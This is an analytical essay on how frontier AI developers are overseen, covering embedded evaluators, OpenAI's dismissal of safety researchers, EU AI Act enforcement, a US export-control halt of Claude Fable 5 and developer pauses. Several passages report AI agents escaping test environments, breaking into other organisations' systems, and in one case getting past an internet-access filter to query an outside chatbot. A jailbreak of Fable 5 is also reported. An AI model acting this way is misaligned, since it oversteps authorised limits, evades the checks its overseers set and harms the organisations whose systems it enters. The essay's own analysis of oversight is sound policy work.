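The United States has no comparable regulator for AI. Without one, a handful of small evaluators, mostly non-profits, have become unusually important, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, working at OpenAI's offices for six days.

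In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) count these as the first two embedded assessments of leading AI developers. They note that the second was limited because the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees.

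Within a week of those promises, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an industry group. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. No leading AI developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. They should disclose other conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control.
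- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to go directly to the company's board, and the company should be able to request only time-limited redactions, for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, whether by lawsuit or through an evaluator's funding.
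- Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The letter covers payment, information and publication in some detail, but it leaves the companies to appoint evaluators and sets no specific rule about where an evaluator's staff may work next.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, turn such principles into seven practical questions: what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, how findings become public, and who hears about problems that the developer has not fixed. Several of the answers affect how independent an evaluator is. For example, visits can happen when the developer chooses or, as in Gujarat, unannounced. They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every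 quarter. They also say that a developer should give reasons for refusing a request for information, that the evaluator should say whether any redaction is material to its conclusions, and that serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board and eventually to government. They suggest cooling-off periods for evaluators' staff, mainly to protect company secrets, but these would also weaken the incentive to please a developer in the hope of a job there.

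The developers have published their own standards. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator: enough expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. OpenAI describes outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation". According to a Stan Ventures summary, OpenAI reviews evaluators' drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information, and pays evaluators in money or subsidised computing whatever the result. Some evaluators also set rules for themselves. Apollo Research, for instance, removes staff with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

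The companies still choose their examiners. Anthropic likens its scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but bank examiners have a legal right to enter and the bank does not select them. The difference can affect how much time examiners get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release and received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

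Funding for evaluators varies. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, which appears to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business. The arrangement also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own standard, which Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes as requiring that evaluators hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

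METR takes no ordinary payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that it has disclosed an incentive to keep relations cordial, because the companies give it free use of their products and access to unpublished models. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts staff from AI companies, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations, so an evaluator with no such connections may lack the necessary expertise.

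A central fund that paid evaluators a fixed fee and assigned them to developers would address several of these problems. Developers could pay into it, as long as they had no say over who received the money. The return visits in Gujarat's system would be harder to copy. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, but AI safety has few measurements of that kind. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A fund could therefore hardly pay evaluators for accuracy on that question, but it could pay a second team to repeat part of the first team's work.

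### Contracts signed and reports published

By late November 2026 the two developers had announced the arrangements below. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, which quotes the companies' announcements.

| Developer and evaluator | Announced | Work | Main limits |
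|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | September | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| Anthropic and METR | 15 October | Risks, incidents and company practices, with employee-like access for six people | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | October | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
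| OpenAI and Apollo Research | November | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; restrictions on using what employees say |
| OpenAI and METR | November | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI and Transluce | November | Quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour; six weeks | No public results on models used only internally |
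| OpenAI and Goodfire | November | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR the most freedom to publish. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both developers were seeking much more control over publication. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

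OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" to internal systems and linking the work to its commitments under a White House accord. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, and the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk to only a limited set of people. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the company down. These are pilots, however, and a further assessment by Transluce with broader access is planned for early 2027.

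METR's publications over the year show how control over publication works in practice. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR let the participating developers approve which non-public information it could disclose. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

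Two reports on Anthropic followed on 5 November. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says they came from a project that began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. METR worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff. The main finding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

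METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator whose client could edit the report would have found that harder to publish.

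According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, but the redactions leave the public few ways to test METR's judgment. A second evaluator with the same access could provide the kind of check that the return visits provided in Gujarat, without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

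### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody specified which communication was at fault or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents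 think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. All three warned that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from raising concerns or working with outsiders.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders wrote in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also repeated the company's commitment to outside assessors and declined to argue the individual cases in public. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's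 *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Either way, the effect on evaluators may be much the same. Employees who hear that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an evaluator, but not exactly what they did wrong, have good reason to tell the next evaluator less. According to CNBC, Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Charnock and colleagues value interviews because staff know things about safety systems that no document records, and a nervous employee is likely to keep those things back.

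Clear written permission would reduce the problem and make a real breach easier to prove. Anthropic's agreement partly provides it. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, apart from the excluded categories. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on retaliation protects evaluators but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

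OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The attestation requirement guards against publishing an employee's mistaken remark, but it gives the company some control over evidence that might embarrass it. thezvi reports that the three dismissed researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

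### Independence from the government

A regulator can be free of the industry and still depend on the politicians who appoint its leaders. For most of the last century, American law limited that dependence for some regulators. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the President from removing a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court narrowed this protection in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), ruling that Congress could not extend it to the single director of a powerful agency.

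In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming any of the permitted grounds. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement. In September the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In December it heard argument on whether to overrule the 1935 decision that protects commissioners from such dismissals, and on whether courts can reinstate a dismissed official at all. As of December 2025 the protection already had little practical value, because a dismissed commissioner could be kept out of office for as long as the litigation lasted. The Court had indicated in May 2025 that it might treat the Federal Reserve, the central bank, differently.

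The FTC has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers, Tom's Guide reports, while CNBC quotes the President praising AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". If he can fire commissioners for displeasing him, they will find it hard to take the investigation further than he wants.

Presidential control of regulators is defensible because voters can hold a president responsible for a bad regulator, and a president who can remove officials can also remove captured ones. But this works only if the president wants to remove them, and Japan's nuclear regulator answered to a ministry that wanted more reactors. In the United States, state officials provide some independence from the federal government. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and the president cannot dismiss the state's attorney general.

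## The authority to demand information and order a halt

In November 2000 a large clinical trial called VIGOR found that patients taking the painkiller Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older drug, naproxen. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed the result in February 2001, but the agency had no power to order new wording on the label. It had to negotiate with the manufacturer, Merck, and the new label appeared in April 2002, about 14 months later. The FDA spent part of that time reviewing data. It could have moved to take Vioxx off the market, but that would have been a drastic response to a risk it was still assessing. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial pointed to the same danger. Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes in 2007.

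Oversight can correct a problem only if someone with the power to act knows about it. In the Vioxx case, the people who knew about the problem lacked a suitable power. Sometimes the people with the power don't know, as when OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal sat in an inbox for public tips. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. She was discussing a proposal for the US government to examine new AI models before release, under which officials would not necessarily have been able to block a model that worried them.

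### The ladder of powers

An overseer's powers form a rough ladder, from mild to severe:

- *Request information.* The overseer can require documents, test results and incident reports. This is cheap, but it yields only what the company knows and chooses to write down.
- *Enter and test.* Inspectors can visit, question staff and run their own tests, so they no longer depend on the company's account.
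- *Publish.* Customers, investors and other governments can respond to what the overseer found.
- *Fine.* A breach now costs money, though the product stays in use.
- *Restrict.* The overseer can limit who may use the product, or for what.
- *Withdraw.* Nobody may use it, and the company may have to recall copies already sold.

The first two powers serve the detecting and judging steps of the oversight loop, and the others serve the acting step.

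An overseer that can close a business still needs milder sanctions to reliably obtain documents from it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explain that an extreme sanction is out of proportion to most breaches, so an overseer who has nothing else will seldom use it, and companies know that.

Suppose that withdrawing a popular AI model would cost its users €500 million. An overseer whose only penalty is withdrawal will not impose that cost over an incident report filed two weeks late. In practice, the developer can ignore any duty whose breach does less than €500 million of damage. The overseer could credibly threaten a €5 million fine, because it would fall on the developer alone.

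Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only when a company refuses to cooperate. They still want a severe sanction available as a last resort, because companies respond faster to a polite request when they know the regulator could impose one.

However, escalating one step at a time uses up the time available to correct a problem. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black note in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that this approach may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks, where an overseer may have to go straight to stronger measures. An overseer therefore needs permission to skip steps and some rule about when to do so.

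### What a fine can deter

A fine works by making a breach unprofitable. If *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *F* the size of the fine and *G* the gain from the breach, a company that cares only about money will comply when

*pF* > *G*

The European Union's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine is €600 million. If the chance of paying it is 20%, the expected fine is €120 million. If the developer could earn an extra €200 million by skipping some required safety work and releasing a model two months early, it would come out €80 million ahead on average by breaking the law.

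To deter that breach, the overseer would have to raise the chance of a fine above one in three, or legislators would have to raise the ceiling above 5% of turnover. Delay weakens the threat further. If the developer expects to pay three years later and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the €120 million shrinks to about €90 million. These figures also assume the maximum fine, but the actual amount depends on the breach's nature, gravity and duration, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. However, a real company also worries about its reputation, lawsuits and losing staff, which adds to the deterrent.

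Unlike a fine, a halt removes the gain itself. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model before a rival is worth €5 billion to the same developer. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine, the developer would keep €4.4 billion, whereas a halt before release would leave it with none of the gain. The overseer doesn't have to estimate how much the breach is worth, because a halt removes the whole gain, whatever its size.

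Detection matters just as much for a halt, though. A 20% chance of a halt reduces the developer's expected gain by €1 billion, over eight times as much as the fine does, but €4 billion remains. If the halt comes after six months of sales, the company also keeps the revenue from those months. And users lose something in a halt even when the overseer is right, whereas a fine mostly transfers money.

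### Who can do what about AI

By December 2026 the powers over AI were very uneven. The table compares the main ones.

| Overseer or arrangement | Information and testing | Financial penalty | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
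| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | None |
| US Commerce Department, under export law | Testing by voluntary agreement | Penalties for unlicensed exports | Can require a licence for foreign access, though the law is unclear |
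| UK AI Security Institute | Testing by voluntary agreement | None | None |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None | None |

The two state laws mostly concern disclosure. A penalty of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the laws rely heavily on what the public and other officials do with the published information. California also ties most reportable incidents to death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion like the one at Medicare might not count. Developers have had to register under the New York law since November, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers.

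The UK's institute is a government body with technical staff but no legal right to access models, though developers give it access anyway. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists it among the organisations that tried to break the safeguards of the company's Fable 5 model before launch. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements, as Hatheway notes.

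The White House accord also relies on promises. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor told the board about a dangerous model, the board could ignore the warning without breaking any law.

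### How the European Commission has used its powers

On paper, the European Commission has nearly all of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents under Article 91. It can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access, including to source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can evaluate models before release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

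The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses a request. The ceiling on fines is a problem here too. If keeping a model on sale is worth €5 billion to a company, a €600 million fine might not persuade it to withdraw the model, although openly defying the EU would harm the company in other ways.

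So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that more than 30 companies received them. Some had to explain their security, outside testing and monitoring. Others had not published summaries of their training data.

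The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the questions went out in early November. They covered how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

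Her last remark points to a limit on the power to demand information. If OpenAI had received a legal order for information before it noticed the intrusion at Medicare, it would have honestly reported that nothing had happened. A regulator needs the power to test and search for itself, and the staff and equipment to do it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments for examining advanced models. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties under the Act depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed.

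In early December the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. That would be at least four months after its powers took effect and nearly five after the break-in at Hugging Face. This pace is normal for a regulator that must respect a company's right to answer, and a new office has reason to prepare its first case carefully, but the process would be far too slow if a model were doing damage now.

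Three further obstacles could slow the Commission down. The Act has exemptions for research, which may cover the escapes because they happened during internal work rather than from products on sale, although Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risk. When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the AI Office and national authorities may share responsibility, which Gardhouse and colleagues think could delay intervention. The Commission also faces political pressure from Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

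### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

The United States had no comparable law, yet its government was the first to force a leading model offline. In early June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

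The department relied on export-control law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule would require. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the Fable order as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

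Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the letter fit the law poorly. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality and identified no military-intelligence use. It also treated access to the models as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights or the code. The regulations also exclude finished software from this rule, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the underlying code from it. That exclusion weakens a reply the department could make, that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a technique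 called distillation.

Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible. But he points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it. A legal-technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

The evidence was also in dispute. The government believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards that allowed it to be used for cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the method and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a false accusation.

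Anthropic replied that the demonstration had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the halt achieved little, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could switch to another model. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, faced questions about the decision at a congressional hearing in July. He said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that such assessments were CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

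On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks in the model, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. One official had imposed the halt, made exceptions to it and ended it, without publishing a standard for any of these decisions.

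The order was a very fast but crude emergency brake. Rozenshtein warns that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. He also reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order while his department was in litigation with the company. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that an overseer with only a severe sanction would hardly ever use it. The Fable case raises the worry that such an overseer may use it selectively, against a company the government already dislikes.

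The episode did make milder requests more persuasive. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process becoming permanent. A presidential order that month had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The way officials talk about the scheme makes it only partly voluntary. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal".

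### Halts that developers impose on themselves

A developer can stop its own work faster than any government, because it sees the evidence first and needs nobody's permission. Anthropic once promised to stop work if it could not provide adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

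A reasonable argument for the change is that if one of several equally advanced developers stops, the others will carry on, and the world may end up with the same dangerous models from less careful companies. But a company's lead over its rivals does not affect how dangerous its model is. Two equally advanced developers following the same rule could both continue with models they both believed to be unsafe. A government order covering both would solve this problem, at least within that government's reach.

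OpenAI paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI ended that run and by 25 September had also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Without knowing which account is right, nobody can tell whether the fault behind the pause has been fixed.

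A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI made both decisions itself, on evidence from its own systems. It also decides when to resume, and has said it will restart the paused training once it is confident that it has additional safeguards. Its judgment may be sound, but it loses money and ground to its competitors every day the pause lasts. Nothing obliges it to publish the test that the new safeguards must pass.

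OpenAI deserves some credit for these halts, since they were costly and it acted within days. But they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do when safety and profit conflict, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Customers would not want their agent to enter a government website without being told to. The harder case is a model that serves its users well while endangering other people, because then only outsiders gain from a halt.

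A developer could improve oversight by writing down the conditions for restarting in advance and having an outside evaluator confirm that it has met them. The embedded evaluators have some of the access this requires, but they cannot prolong a pause because they can only report their findings.

### How much discretion an overseer should have

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for giving officials considerable freedom to act, although the Fable order might suggest that they should have less. He favours "supervision", in which a regulator's staff have wide powers to gather information and broad discretion about what to do with it. He accepts that this is risky, because supervisors hold real power and are not always held closely to account. He would therefore allow supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision can, and the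 aim matters more than the danger of trusting public servants with discretion. He thinks that supervising the leading AI developers meets this test.

The case for discretion is strongest where rules go out of date quickly. A rule that required a particular test of chatbots in 2024 would have helped little with agents that break out of their test environments in 2026, whereas a supervisor could have started asking about the agents. A developer can also satisfy a fixed checklist while missing its purpose. But a supervisor who may ask about anything can favour one company over another, and developers know far more about their models than any official does.

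Objections to the Fable decision mostly concern how officials used their discretion. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A law could let the overseer order an immediate halt that expires after, say, 14 days unless the overseer gives written reasons, shows its evidence to an independent reviewer and hears the company's reply. Officials could still act as quickly as they could in June, and a mistaken order would end sooner.

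Some people prefer voluntary arrangements because these can change faster than any statute. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) endorses the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that legislation is essential but slow, while self-governance is less forceful but more nimble. Recent events support the point about speed. Anthropic signed a contract with METR about a month after promising to give outside evaluators access, whereas the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have still not taken effect. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement as quickly as it entered, and Anthropic gave up its pause pledge without asking anyone.

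Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies have bodies like Meta's Oversight Board, to make self-governance harder to abandon. These bodies would have irrevocable funding and members whom the company cannot dismiss without cause, and they would publish reasons for each decision. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2019 to review its decisions about posts on its platforms, so they have an interest in its reputation. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to restore or remove content. It has made more than 300 recommendations, which Meta was free to reject. By the Board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

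They find that Anthropic's arrangement falls short of that standard. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has now appointed a majority of the company's directors. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override some of its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board is also a limited model for AI. Its binding decisions concern particular pieces of content, and a mistaken one does the company little harm. A similar body at an AI developer would need the final say on whether a model stays switched off, which is a far bigger concession for a company to make.

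## The power to leave

Users, employees and investors can leave a failing company without any official's permission. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and contrasted it with voice, which means staying and complaining. Either can prompt the company to correct itself. When customers leave, managers can see from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what. A complaint can describe the fault, but managers may ignore it if they believe the customer will stay anyway, so voice owes much of its influence to the possibility of exit.

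Hirschman also argued, more surprisingly, that easy exit can prevent correction. The people who notice a decline first and mind it most are often the best at complaining, but they are also the quickest to leave. Suppose 50 of the 500 families at a school do nearly all the complaining. If a better school opens nearby and those 50 move, the old school loses a tenth of its pupils and almost all of the pressure to improve. Hirschman's own example was the Nigerian state railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. Its most demanding customers had switched to lorries, and the government covered the lost revenue. Loyalty, the third term in his title, helps by delaying exit, which gives voice more time to work.

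Hirschman reported some evidence for this in a 1980 article that reused the book's title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. In the decade before the First World War, socialist votes and labour militancy were higher in Italian provinces that fewer people left. A 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, found that black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status in similar areas to respond to neighbourhood problems through political action. Segregated housing gave them fewer places to move to. Both findings are correlations, and the Italian provinces also differed in who owned the land, which may explain some of the militancy.

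In the article, Hirschman also corrected his book, which had treated exit as almost free and had given voice too little credit. He now thought voice especially valuable when neither the buyer nor the seller fully understands the product, because a complaint gives details that are missing from "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". He was thinking of day care and psychiatry, but general-purpose AI models seem to fit too. Developers often don't know how a model will behave in a particular workplace, so a hospital helps them more by describing the errors it has found than by cancelling its subscription.

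### When a threat to leave is credible

A threat to leave has force only if the customer would gain by carrying it out. That requires an acceptable alternative and

*B* > *S*

where *B* is the expected benefit of the alternative over the period in question and *S* is the cost of switching to it.

Suppose a public agency uses an AI model to process benefit claims. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists the work involved in leaving a cloud provider, and much of it would apply to leaving the model's provider. The agency would have to rewrite its applications for a different interface, move its data, replace connected services such as monitoring, and retrain its staff. If the rewriting costs €1.4 million, the data and connected services €0.6 million, and the retraining €1 million, *S* is €3 million.

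A rival's model would save the agency €800,000 a year in corrected errors, or €2.4 million over three years. Switching would cost €3 million, so the agency is better off staying with the worse model. Its present supplier can let the gap grow to €1 million a year before leaving becomes worthwhile, or to about €1.33 million if there is a 25% chance that the rival's model will prove no better.

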